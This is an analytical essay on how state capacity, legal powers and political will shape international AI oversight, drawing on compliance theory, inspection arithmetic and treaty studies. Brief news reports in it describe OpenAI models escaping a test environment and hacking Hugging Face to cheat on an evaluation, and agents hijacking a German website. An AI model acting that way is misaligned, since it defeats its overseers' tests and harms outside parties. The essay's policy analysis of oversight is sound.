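# State capacity in international AI governance and its effect on AI safety measures

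## What state capacity means in international AI governance

State capacity is the ability of public bodies to carry out their decisions, using staff, expertise, money, information and organisation. International governance capacity is the same ability for tasks that cross borders, such as overseeing an AI model that a company builds in one country and sells in most others. Many proposals for governing AI assume that stronger public institutions would lead to better-directed safety research, lower risks and safer releases of new models. This is a causal claim, and events in Brussels in the summer of 2026 raised a concrete question about whether it is true.

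On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose AI models. According to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission may now request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers cover the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An official cited by Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, said the Commission's AI safety team had 38 people. Whether 38 is enough depends on what the work consists of and on how much the staffing of a public body affects what companies do.

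### Capacity, legal powers and political will

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann uses the example of the Red Queen, who can have anyone at hand beheaded on a whim but has trouble reaching people out of her sight. The emperors of Rome and China had almost unlimited despotic power but little infrastructural power. The leaders of a modern democracy cannot seize a rival's property, but the tax office can collect income tax at source from nearly everyone.

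State capacity is close to infrastructural power. Mann traces the growth of infrastructural power to practical techniques, including a division of labour between officials, written records, common weights and measures, and fast communication. AI oversight needs similar techniques. For example, a testing agency needs an agreed method of measuring whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, roughly as a market inspector needed standard weights. Mann also cautions that capitalist democracies are strong in relation to individuals and weaker groups but feeble in relation to dominant ones. A government that taxes wages efficiently may still have little control over a few very large technology companies.

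In *What Is Governance?* (2013), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama took up Mann's distinction and defined governance as a government's "ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services". By this definition, governance concerns how well officials carry out a task, regardless of the task's merits. He counts both resources and the professionalism of staff as capacity, and he credits better-trained staff with part of the improvement in developing countries' central banks since the debt crises of the 1980s. He also warns against giving a whole country a single score, because capacity varies between agencies of the same government. A poor, under-resourced state in north-east Brazil nonetheless governed very well, so budgets and headcounts are only a starting point for assessing capacity.

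According to Washington Monthly (2013), Fukuyama's critics complained that he focused on governments and ignored governance by private actors. The criticism has some merit for AI, because developers run many of the safety tests on their own models and employ many of the people who know how to run them. But a public body that relies on outside experts still needs enough knowledge of its own to choose them and to recognise poor work.

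Legal powers are what a body may compel others to do, such as hand over documents, give access to a model or pay a fine. Political will is the readiness of governments to use the capacity and powers they have. Fukuyama's discussion of taxation shows why will should be considered separately from capacity. Researchers often judge a state's capacity by how much tax it collects, but the United States collected far more during the two World Wars than in peacetime. The lower peacetime level reflected a choice about the size of government rather than a lack of capacity.

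Almost no institution has only one of capacity, legal powers and political will, but some come close. The UK's AI Security Institute has capacity but no direct regulatory powers over developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding at almost six times that of its American counterpart, and figures in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* imply eight times. The European Commission has legal powers but only a small staff to exercise them, and no hard case has yet tested its political will. The United Nations' dialogue on AI governance has some political will and little else. Governments agreed to hold it, which is a weak form of political will, but it employs no model testers and cannot make companies disclose anything.

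The American centre shows that a government's will can change quickly while its skill stays the same. In June 2026, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, although its staff kept testing models internally. According to the Associated Press, by November the centre had no permanent leader and its officials were reporting informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House would alter or mute its findings, while other observers thought that closeness to the president might bring it more prominence and money. Fukuyama would treat this as a question of autonomy, meaning how much room political leaders leave an agency to use its own judgement. He expects performance to suffer both when politicians manage every detail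 and when officials escape control altogether.

Implementation means carrying out a measure in practice, as opposed to adopting it on paper. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and that Meta did not. The signatories adopted the code by signing it, but implementing it would mean carrying out the risk assessments and security controls. A company that refused to sign might carry out some of them anyway.

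### Where international capacity can sit

Much of the technical capacity sits in national agencies. AI safety institutes, whatever their official names, are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The American one began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A national body can affect conduct abroad without a treaty. The literature review *International AI Institutions* describes this as the extraterritorial approach and gives export controls on AI chips as an example.

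Agencies can also work through networks. The international network of AI safety institutes grew out of the 2023 summit that the British government convened at Bletchley Park, and it lets national testers cooperate on their methods. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that such arrangements suit AI better than one central authority. They contend that no single government or body will have the capacity to do the work alone, and that a network keeps functioning when one member fails. They accept that members will sometimes duplicate each other's efforts, and see this as a source of useful experiments. Their model is the internet, which runs without a central governing body. The comparison is weaker where a developer does not want to cooperate, because a network can pool only the staff and powers its members bring.

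Intergovernmental bodies are the remaining possibility. *International AI Institutions* counts among these formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization, small secretariats that support a treaty, and informal groups such as the G7. The United Nations has a scientific panel to assess evidence on AI for governments, as well as the dialogue among governments already mentioned. Both stem from the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024. Some politicians and executives want a much stronger body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

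The EU AI Office doesn't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. It is part of the European Commission, serves 27 states and enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models directly against companies, while national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. The Office is the strongest international body, but it still relies on national capacity. OPI, the Greek copyright organisation, points out that effective enforcement will also depend on whether member states designate those authorities and give them adequate resources.

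### Three outcomes and a measure for each

Governments can use safety measures such as public grant programmes to influence which questions safety researchers work on. A programme might, for example, fund methods of monitoring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Running it well requires officials who know which problems companies are working on and which they are neglecting.

Risk reduction is a fall in the likelihood or severity of harm. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Isolating test environments more strictly is a measure against the risk of such incidents.

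Safe deployment means that a developer releases a model only when test results support the release, adds safeguards and continues to monitor the model's behavior. The obvious measure is pre-deployment testing by an outside body, which can delay the release. According to Transformer, the US administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026 before approving it.

Success on one outcome does not guarantee success on another. For example, a grant programme can produce excellent research that no developer uses. Similarly, a rule that applied only at release would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation.

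### From rule to conduct

A public body affects these outcomes through a sequence of steps. Lawmakers or officials make a rule, an authority obtains information about what a developer is doing, experts assess the information, someone with authority acts on their assessment, and the developer changes what it is doing. A shortage of capacity can stop this process at any step.

Rule-making needs people who know what the rules should require. According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, the EU unit that now supervises the most capable models spent part of the previous two years preparing the code of practice. A government without such people can still pass a law, but the law will probably be too vague to enforce or copy the developers' own description of good practice.

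States also need information about the companies they regulate. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information (on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Some concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Officials have to frame such questions, read the replies and notice what a company has left out. Where they have no independent source, they depend on what companies volunteer. The Commission learned of the summer's hacking incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue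 AI agent hacks* (2026). Companies do not always come forward promptly. Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI officials knew about another incident, in which the company's agents hijacked a German website, for weeks before the public did. Scientific panels have the same problem, since researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get the data that climate scientists take for granted.

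Regulators also need to be able to judge the information they receive. Mondaq notes that the AI Office may evaluate a model itself when a provider's information is insufficient. Without evaluators, computing power and suitable tests, however, it can check only whether the paperwork is complete. Expertise also has little effect if the body that has it lacks authority and standing, as the American centre did. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government imposed export controls on it, and that the evaluations appear to have had little influence on the decision.

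Acting against an AI company takes lawyers, defensible evidence, speed and political will. The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it may face political pressure not to. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". If the Commission now hesitates over an AI company, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it lacks staff or political will.

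The developer takes the last step, and the authority needs the capacity to confirm that it has happened. Verification means checking whether a state or company does what it has promised. Without it, developers may never carry out a corrective order. Developers may also change their behavior early because they expect an inspection, in which case an effective regulator would take few enforcement actions.

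Spending on extra capacity helps most at the step where capacity is scarcest. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a rule exists and that each of the four remaining steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, given success at the step before. The rule then changes conduct through this route in about 41 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If expert judgement instead succeeds 10 percent of the time and the other three steps always succeed, the figure is 10 percent, and hiring more lawyers will not raise it.

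### Why correlation is not enough

A correlation between state capacity and the number of safety measures in operation would be weak evidence that capacity produces those measures. Governments that worry about AI tend to build testing agencies, pass laws and press companies in private, so their concern could produce the whole correlation even if the agencies achieved nothing. Causation can run the other way too, since a serious incident may prompt a government to hire. Capable testers also find more faults, so a country with a good agency may appear to have more dangerous models.

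Comparing countries is also difficult because a handful of developers sell much the same models everywhere. If the British institute's testers persuade a company to repair a safeguard, American users get the repair too. A comparison of the two markets would then show no benefit from the institute, even if it was entirely responsible for the repair.

One also cannot infer capacity from good results. Fukuyama rejects outputs as a measure of state quality because so much else affects them. Two regulators of equal capacity can get different results if one faces a society better organised to resist. If safe releases counted as proof of capacity, the claim that capacity causes safe releases would also be true by definition.

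The effect of state capacity on AI safety measures is the difference between what a developer implements when the responsible body has high capacity and what the same developer would have implemented if that body had low capacity but the same legal powers and political will. Researchers can observe only one of these outcomes in a given case, so they have to estimate the other.

Records of individual cases can be persuasive if they show that public testers found a flaw the developer had missed, that the developer had planned to release the model regardless, and that it changed the model or the release date after hearing from the testers. A company's public thanks to an agency is much weaker evidence, because companies gain from looking cooperative. Comparisons between agencies of the same government also help because they hold the general level of national concern roughly constant.

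A change in capacity that had nothing to do with concern about AI would be better evidence of capacity's effect. The American centre's troubles do not qualify, because the White House's attitude to its work changed at the same time. EU hiring is more promising. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes slow recruitment to rigid pay scales, which have little to do with how worried EU officials are about AI. The Commission has also proposed 38 additional posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. In August 2026 the Office's legal powers increased sharply while its staff stayed roughly the same. If the posts are approved, its staff will increase sharply without a change in powers, and researchers could compare how companies behaved after each change. The comparison would still cover only one office in a turbulent period, and a major incident or trade dispute between the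 two changes could spoil it.

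## What theories of compliance predict about capacity

Scholars of international law and politics have argued since the early 1990s about why states break agreements they have signed. Some say that governments often lack the staff, knowledge or money to do what they promised. Others say that governments break promises when they benefit from it. The dispute matters for AI because under the first explanation extra capacity would help a willing government or company comply, while under the second it would help an inspector catch an unwilling one.

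### States that cannot comply

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, set out what scholars call the management view. They assume that states tend to keep their agreements, though they accept that nobody can prove this assumption or its opposite. Officials save effort by following a rule instead of weighing its advantages and drawbacks every time. States also help to write the treaties they sign, and most governments feel bound by law. When a state falls short, they think the reason is usually vague treaty language, limited capacity or the time that social and economic change takes, and seldom deliberate violation.

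Their argument about capacity depends on whose behavior a treaty has to change. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water applied to something only governments do, and even a poor government can refrain from exploding a bomb. A treaty to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent is harder to carry out, because power companies and drivers produce the gas. The government has to pass a law, write detailed regulations and enforce them. Even a government with the political will to do this needs scientific judgement, competent officials and money. Most AI agreements would resemble the sulphur treaty, because a government can promise that frontier models will be tested before release, but private companies train and release them.

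Chayes and Chayes found a clear example in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of the member states had fully met their duty to report how much of the chemicals they consumed. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that lacked the knowledge to collect the data, so threats would have achieved little. The parties and the treaty's secretariat helped these countries to report, with some success. The Protocol was also the first treaty whose parties committed to giving developing countries significant financial help with the costs of compliance.

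Rich states fall short too. UN inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which presumably had the greatest will and ability to control such exports. Governments that restrict AI chip exports face a similar task.

### Agreements that ask for little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that high compliance may show only that most treaties require little. They imagine a school-board member who counts the mistakes at school concerts. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, yet its orchestras make as few mistakes as those of a neighbouring district, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras now play easier pieces. States also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a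 treaty that they expect everyone to break. Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

On this enforcement view, deeper agreements need heavier punishment. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two states that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. As the agreed cut grows, the treaty's benefits rise, but the temptation to cheat rises faster. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent will hold if each side responds to cheating with two periods of renewed protection. Even a threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the payoffs they assumed.

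Their historical cases fit the pattern fairly well. The American-Soviet SALT II treaty let each side increase its total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, so neither had much reason to cheat. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s was more ambitious, and its parties cheated. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret, while the United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000. Neither navy lacked the capacity to weigh its ships. In international fisheries, the main violators were often developed states that could have afforded to monitor their catches.

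Oil tanker regulation is the most useful case for AI. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, with little success. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues emphasise the sanction, but the new rule also made inspection much easier, because officials can see a tank in port but usually miss a discharge in mid-ocean. The case can't separate the effect of better detection from that of harsher punishment.

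Chayes and Chayes have a good answer to the charge that treaties are shallow: states often start with a weak agreement and tighten it. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer required only cooperation on research and policy. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required a 50 percent cut in chlorofluorocarbons, and by 1990 the parties had agreed to phase them out. But Downs and colleagues cite economists who found that polluters were prepared to make the original cuts anyway.

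Defenders of the enforcement view must explain why so many agreements survive without formal penalties. Their best reply is that states can punish each other informally. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai credits Downs and colleagues with showing that the expectation of punishment supported some American-Soviet arms agreements that had no enforcement provisions. Still, Downs and colleagues concede that their argument would fail if serious conflicts of interest turned out to be much rarer than game theorists believe.

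### What to expect from AI companies and governments

If the management view is right, failures to implement AI safety measures will be most common where expertise is scarce or the rules are vague. Training, money, clearer guidance and more time should reduce them. If the enforcement view is right, failures will be most common among those with the most to gain from cheating. These are probably the leading AI developers and the states that host them, and training will make little difference to either.

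A company that can afford to build a frontier model can presumably afford to test it, which favours the enforcement view. But it can't run tests that nobody has invented. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the science of model evaluation as still in its early stages and warn that many important properties may remain hard to verify. A developer could therefore run every available test in good faith and still miss a danger. The timing of failures would help distinguish a lack of capacity from a lack of incentive. A developer that lacks good methods should miss problems at all times, while one that responds to incentives should cut corners mainly when a rival is about to release a competing model.

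The EU's code of practice raises the same problem as the school orchestras. If it mostly describes what the signatories were already doing, perfect compliance would reveal very little about the AI Office's capacity.

Full compliance can also fail to achieve a rule's purpose. Chayes and Chayes mention that the members of the international whaling convention kept within their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed. A developer might likewise pass every required test and release a dangerous model because officials had required the wrong tests. Setting the rules well also takes capacity, and neither theory covers this in much detail.

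### An inspection example

Suppose that skipping a safety test gains a developer €200 million, because its model reaches the market earlier. The fine for a breach that the authority discovers is €600 million. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A developer that cares only about money will run the test if the expected fine exceeds the gain:

chance of detection × €600 million > €200 million

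The chance of detection must therefore exceed one third.

If developers release 12 models a year and an inspection office fully checks 3 of them at random, finding 80 percent of the breaches in those it checks, the chance of detection is 3/12 × 0.8, or 0.2. The expected fine is then €120 million, and a developer still saves money by skipping the test. With 6 checks, the chance rises to 0.4 and the expected fine to €240 million, so running the test is cheaper. With 5 checks, the chance is exactly one third, and the expected fine equals what the developer saves by skipping the test. An office that checks only 3 models wouldn't deter the developer even if it found every breach in them, because it would still miss every breach in the other 9.

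In this example, going from 3 checks to 4 does not change the developer's conduct, and neither does going from 6 to 12. Real developers differ in what they gain from skipping a test, so compliance would rise more gradually with the number of checks. Even so, a study of a small increase in staff could find no effect when a larger increase would have improved compliance.

Now suppose that political leaders fear a trade dispute and allow a fine of only €60 million. The developer would gain €200 million and lose only €60 million even if it were certain to be caught, so no number of checks would deter it.

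The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the legal maximum fine and the share of that maximum that the government is prepared to impose. Detection depends largely on capacity, the maximum on legal powers and the share on political will. Because these factors multiply, extra inspectors add more deterrence when the government is readier to punish, and none if it never will. Capacity and will can partly compensate for each other, but neither can replace the other. An office that checks all 12 models has a 0.8 chance of detection and can deter with any fine above €250 million. A fine below €200 million fails however many inspectors the office employs, because the chance of detection can't exceed 100 percent. A determined government with 3 checks a year also fails, because it can't fine more than the law allows.

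Broader legal powers can reduce the number of inspections needed. If the authority could also take away the developer's gain, for example by keeping the model off the market, a developer it caught would lose the €200 million as well as paying the full €600 million. The required chance of detection would then fall to one quarter, and four checks a year would be enough. Detaining oil tankers worked in much the same way.

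Scher and Thiergart describe a related trade-off in agreements between states, where political will can make up for missing technology. Most of the verification methods they review, including tamper-resistant processors that would report what AI chips are doing, need years of research. Governments that admit foreign inspectors to their data centres can often manage without such technology. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras, though somebody would still have to employ and train them.

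### When one capable state is enough

The example has a single authority, but when several states are involved, the value of capacity depends on how their efforts combine. In the 1980s, the economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the terms "best-shot" and "weakest-link" for two of the possibilities, and Scott Barrett later applied them to global problems. A best-shot good depends on the largest single effort, so one country that deflects an asteroid protects all the others. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, where the smallest effort determines the result, because the disease would have survived if a single country had failed to stop it spreading. With a summation good the efforts add up, as cuts in greenhouse gas emissions do.

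The table shows four states with capacities of 9, 5, 3 and 1 on an invented scale, and what happens if a donor pays for two extra units.

| Capacities of the four states | Best-shot good | Summation good | Weakest-link good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 5, 3, 1 (at the start) | 9 | 18 | 1 |
| 11, 5, 3, 1 (two units to the strongest) | 11 | 20 | 1 |
| 9, 5, 3, 3 (two units to the weakest) | 9 | 20 | 3 |

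Safety research is close to a best-shot good, so one capable state may be enough to provide it. If one government funds a reliable way to detect when a model is hiding its abilities, and publishes it, every other government with the skill to apply it can use it. But a government may keep its method secret, or be tempted to wait for another to pay for the research. Several programmes are also safer than one, because nobody knows in advance which line of research will succeed.

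Containing a dangerous model looks more like a weakest-link good. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone who steals them can run the model wherever enough suitable chips are available. Strict security in twenty countries is little help if another country hosts an unguarded copy. However, Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating AI chips in a few places, for instance through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. While that lasts, containment depends on the least capable of the states with substantial computing power. Building up a regulator in a country with hardly any AI chips would do little for containment today.

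Incident reporting is roughly a summation good, because each country's reports add to what all of them know.

These distinctions help to settle where each theory of compliance applies. A best-shot good needs little enforcement, since a capable state may gain enough to provide it alone. The management view suits a weakest-link good that every state wants, because no state gains by lagging behind and the stronger states benefit from helping the weakest. The enforcement view fits better if a state keeps its oversight weak to attract AI companies, because technical assistance won't change that policy. With summation goods, each state has an incentive to leave the work to others, so these goods usually need some enforcement as well.

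### Formal models of monitoring

A research group around computer scientist The Anh Han at Teesside University has built mathematical models in which regulators have to pay to monitor AI companies. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), Alalawi, Bova and colleagues model users deciding whether to adopt an AI system, developers deciding whether to follow safety rules, and regulators deciding whether to enforce them. Participants copy others in the same role who are doing better, rather than calculating their best move, as is usual in evolutionary game theory.

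A developer in this model gains by complying when

*u* × *x* × *z* > *c*

Here *u* is the punishment for unsafe development, *x* is the share of users who adopt the system, *z* is the share of regulators who enforce the rules, and *c* is the extra cost of building safely. In the simulations, *u* is 1.5 and *c* is 0.5, so *x* × *z* must exceed one third, the same threshold as in the inspection example.

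In the basic version of Alalawi and colleagues' model, enforcement costs regulators money and brings them nothing, so they give it up. Raising the punishment doesn't help, because no one is left to impose it. The researchers then try paying regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. In some simulations this produces an endless cycle in which regulators enforce, developers become safe, regulators stop enforcing because there is no one left to catch, and unsafe development returns.

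A second remedy, which works better, lets users see each regulator's reputation and refuse to adopt systems that a bad regulator oversees. Regulators receive funding worth 4 when users adopt a system. If enforcement costs 0.5, a regulator with a good reputation takes in more than it spends, and the model can settle into safe development and well-founded trust. If enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses money even when all users adopt the system and all developers comply, and the remedy fails. Alalawi and colleagues conclude that governments should invest in their own ability to assess large AI systems.

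The result supports the case for capacity, but some of the model's assumptions are generous. In the model, a regulator that enforces the rules catches every unsafe developer it meets, so the model can't show how many inspectors are enough. The regulator's funding also depends on adoption, which fits a private auditor better than a tax-funded institute. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out competition between regulatory blocs and don't fully capture the race between AI companies. Companies in the model also can't move to a country with lighter rules. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) addresses how users would learn what regulators and developers are doing, another gap in the model, by adding commentators who can investigate developers. *Trust or Check?* (2026) examines users who do their own monitoring and finds that the cost of checking strongly influences whether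 companies develop safely, and that companies can shift growing risks onto users when checking is expensive.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a race between two companies to be first with a new AI capability, in which a company that skips safety work moves faster. Government-licensed private regulators choose whether to pay for high-quality detection, and they slow down any unsafe company they catch. The companies can see how good their regulator is before deciding how to behave.

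Suppose the government pays regulators a bounty for every unsafe company they catch. Companies behave safely under a good regulator, so it earns no bounties and stops investing. The companies then return to unsafe development. Bova and colleagues propose paying regulators whether or not they catch anyone, and taking the money back when they miss a breach they should have found. In their main example, this sustains good regulation much of the time. A finance ministry could easily repeat the bounty scheme's mistake with a public agency. It might cut a testing institute's budget because the institute has found few violations, even though the institute's work may be why there were few.

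In this model, too much detection can leave society worse off. The best detection rate in one set of simulations is about 60 percent. Above that, companies slow down even when the risk is low enough, and the benefits of speed large enough, for society to prefer that they go ahead. The figure depends on assumed values, so it isn't a suitable target for a real office. The model also assumes that a single government has the power to make every company accept a regulator and the capacity to discover what the regulators missed.

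*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the problem to two governments, each deciding whether to pause or advance its AI programme. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so they race. One government can propose a level of monitoring, which the other accepts or refuses, and both pay for it in advance. Neither will pay more than it gains from avoiding the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint pause is worth 10 to each government and a race is worth 6. Each will then spend up to 4 on monitoring. If the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs one government 3 and the other 5, the second refuses and both race. Cutting the second government's cost to 3 would make the pause possible. The model covers only one round of decisions and leaves out any later punishment for breaking the pause.

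### Could more capacity make matters worse?

Governments can use capacity for purposes other than safety. Mann's infrastructural power helps rulers carry out whatever they decide. Officials who can judge whether a model is useful for cyberattacks can also advise an intelligence service on how to carry them out with it. A government that organises engineers, electricity and computing power well can build more capable models sooner, and its rivals may speed up in response. Testing institutes can also acquire new aims, as the American centre's successive names suggest.

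Chayes and Chayes describe an episode, in another context, that supports the objection. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, but Congress insisted that it respect the traditional reading of a treaty that banned tests of their components. The Defense Department set up a legal unit to review each planned test against an intricate set of rules. The unit applied the rules conscientiously and concluded that the tested items could not work as real components, often because of design limits that outsiders could not necessarily observe. The rules were classified, and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. The unit had plenty of capacity and used it to keep a contested programme going without giving the Soviets any way to check.

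In the two-government model, the effect of capacity on an agreement depends on the kind of capacity. Money that makes monitoring cheaper widens the range of agreements both governments will accept. If a government spends the same money on faster AI development, it gains more from breaking the agreement, so deterring it takes more monitoring and an agreement becomes less likely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first state to defect the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race.

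The objection is therefore strong against the claim that state capacity in general makes AI safer, but weaker against the narrower claim about capacity to monitor. Monitoring also has risks. Inspectors may learn secrets that help their own country's developers, and a government that wrongly trusts its testers may approve an unsafe release that it would otherwise have delayed. Giving the work to a body that no single state controls might offer some protection. Dai notes that under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty organisation itself carries out routine and special inspections. A single government would find it harder to use such an inspectorate for its own purposes, although the inspectorate would still depend on governments for money and access.

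## Statistical studies of older international safety regimes

International agreements on trade, pollution, aviation and disease are old enough that researchers can compare what happened afterwards in many states. Studies of treaty design mostly test legal powers, such as whether an agreement allows sanctions. Studies of European Union law come closer to testing capacity, because they compare members with more and less efficient bureaucracies. In aviation and health, international bodies score capacity directly, but the scores are difficult to connect to accidents and deaths.

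### Do treaties achieve their aims?

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). According to the lead author's summary for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records in a ten-year project and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, an interview with a co-author, reports that only about 82 of these gave their results in enough detail for the team to combine them statistically.

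The 82 studies measured very different outcomes, so the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). Suppose one treaty cut deaths by an estimated 2 percent with a standard error of 1, and another cut them by an estimated 10 percent with a standard error of 10. The first treaty has a Z of 2 and the second a Z of only 1, although the second treaty's estimated effect is five times as large. A Z-statistic is therefore a better guide to whether a treaty had any effect than to how large that effect was.

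*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the results for policymakers. Trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. Some may have done harm. Studies found worse human rights practices and more child labour after states joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them. They accept that some of the treaties without measurable effects may not have been studied rigorously enough.

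The team compared four kinds of accountability mechanism in treaties outside trade and finance: complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with more effective treaties. This appears to favour the enforcement view over the management view, but the team compared what treaties provide for on paper. A treaty counts as having oversight even if its oversight committee has three staff and meets once a year, so the finding doesn't show that well-staffed oversight is useless. It is consistent with the earlier inspection example, in which detection deters nobody unless a penalty follows.

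The definition of enforcement also matters. The team's research protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" alongside legal penalties and fines. Poirier and Hoffman give harsher examples. An AI safety institute that publishes unfavourable test results but cannot fine anyone would have an enforcement tool under the protocol's definition, but under a narrower one it would offer only transparency, for which the synthesis found no benefit.

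States also choose which treaties to join, so members and non-members may have differed from the start. Governments may accept sanctions mainly where they already expect to comply, as Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow agreements would suggest. Treaties with sanctions would then look effective even if nobody used the sanctions. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that this selection had distorted earlier estimates of treaties' effects. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replied that a treaty can both attract states that are inclined to comply and constrain them once they have joined. It questioned von Stein's statistical method and argued that selection explained little of the difference between her results and the earlier ones.

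The synthesis may have the same problem. Poirier and Hoffman report larger effects when studies measured a treaty's impact from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. They think negotiating and signing may change governments' behavior by socializing officials into new norms. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change course, and the treaty would then get credit for that decision.

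Trade treaties have probably succeeded partly because of their subject. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so each has a reason to complain when another breaks its commitments. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange, since one government gains little when another treats its own citizens better. In disarmament, a single state that cheats can endanger all the others, which is why independent inspection is important. Commitments on dangerous AI capabilities look most like disarmament, while commitments to protect a country's own citizens from unfair automated decisions look more like human rights treaties, which have a poor record.

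### Power and bureaucracy in the European Union

EU members are a useful group for studying capacity because the same Commission and the same court enforce a largely common body of law across all of them. Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010), in *Obstinate and Inefficient*, used more than 6,300 violations of European law to study why some members break it more often than others. An earlier version, Börzel, Dudziak and colleagues (2007), in *Recalcitrance, Inefficiency, and Support for European Integration*, gives the period as 1978 to 1999. The researchers derived predictions from the enforcement view, the management view and a third view, which emphasises legitimacy, and tested them in combination.

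A model that combined enforcement and management explained the pattern best. Powerful states were the most likely to violate the law, while small states with efficient bureaucracies complied best. Capacity also mattered among powerful states. Britain, then a member, had about as much political power as Italy but a much more efficient bureaucracy, and complied far more. The 2007 version contrasts Britain and Germany with France and Italy in the same way. These comparisons are informative because they hold power roughly constant, although the countries also differ in their legal traditions and party politics.

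The main weakness is that the data record cases the Commission pursued, and Börzel (2001) stated that no data measure the actual level of non-compliance. In the preface to *Why Noncompliance*, Börzel (2021) also recalls that the totals in the Commission's annual reports did not match the individual cases listed in the annexes. When she said she would use her own hand-coded figures, an official objected that this would undermine the credibility of the published data. The Commission then offered her cases from its internal database on condition that she drop her own figures.

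If the Commission hesitated to pursue powerful governments, those governments would appear more law-abiding than they were. They still had the worst records, so such hesitation can't explain the finding about power. The finding about capacity is less secure. A skilled ministry may be better at concealing a breach or persuading the Commission to drop a case, which would make an efficient bureaucracy look more compliant than it is.

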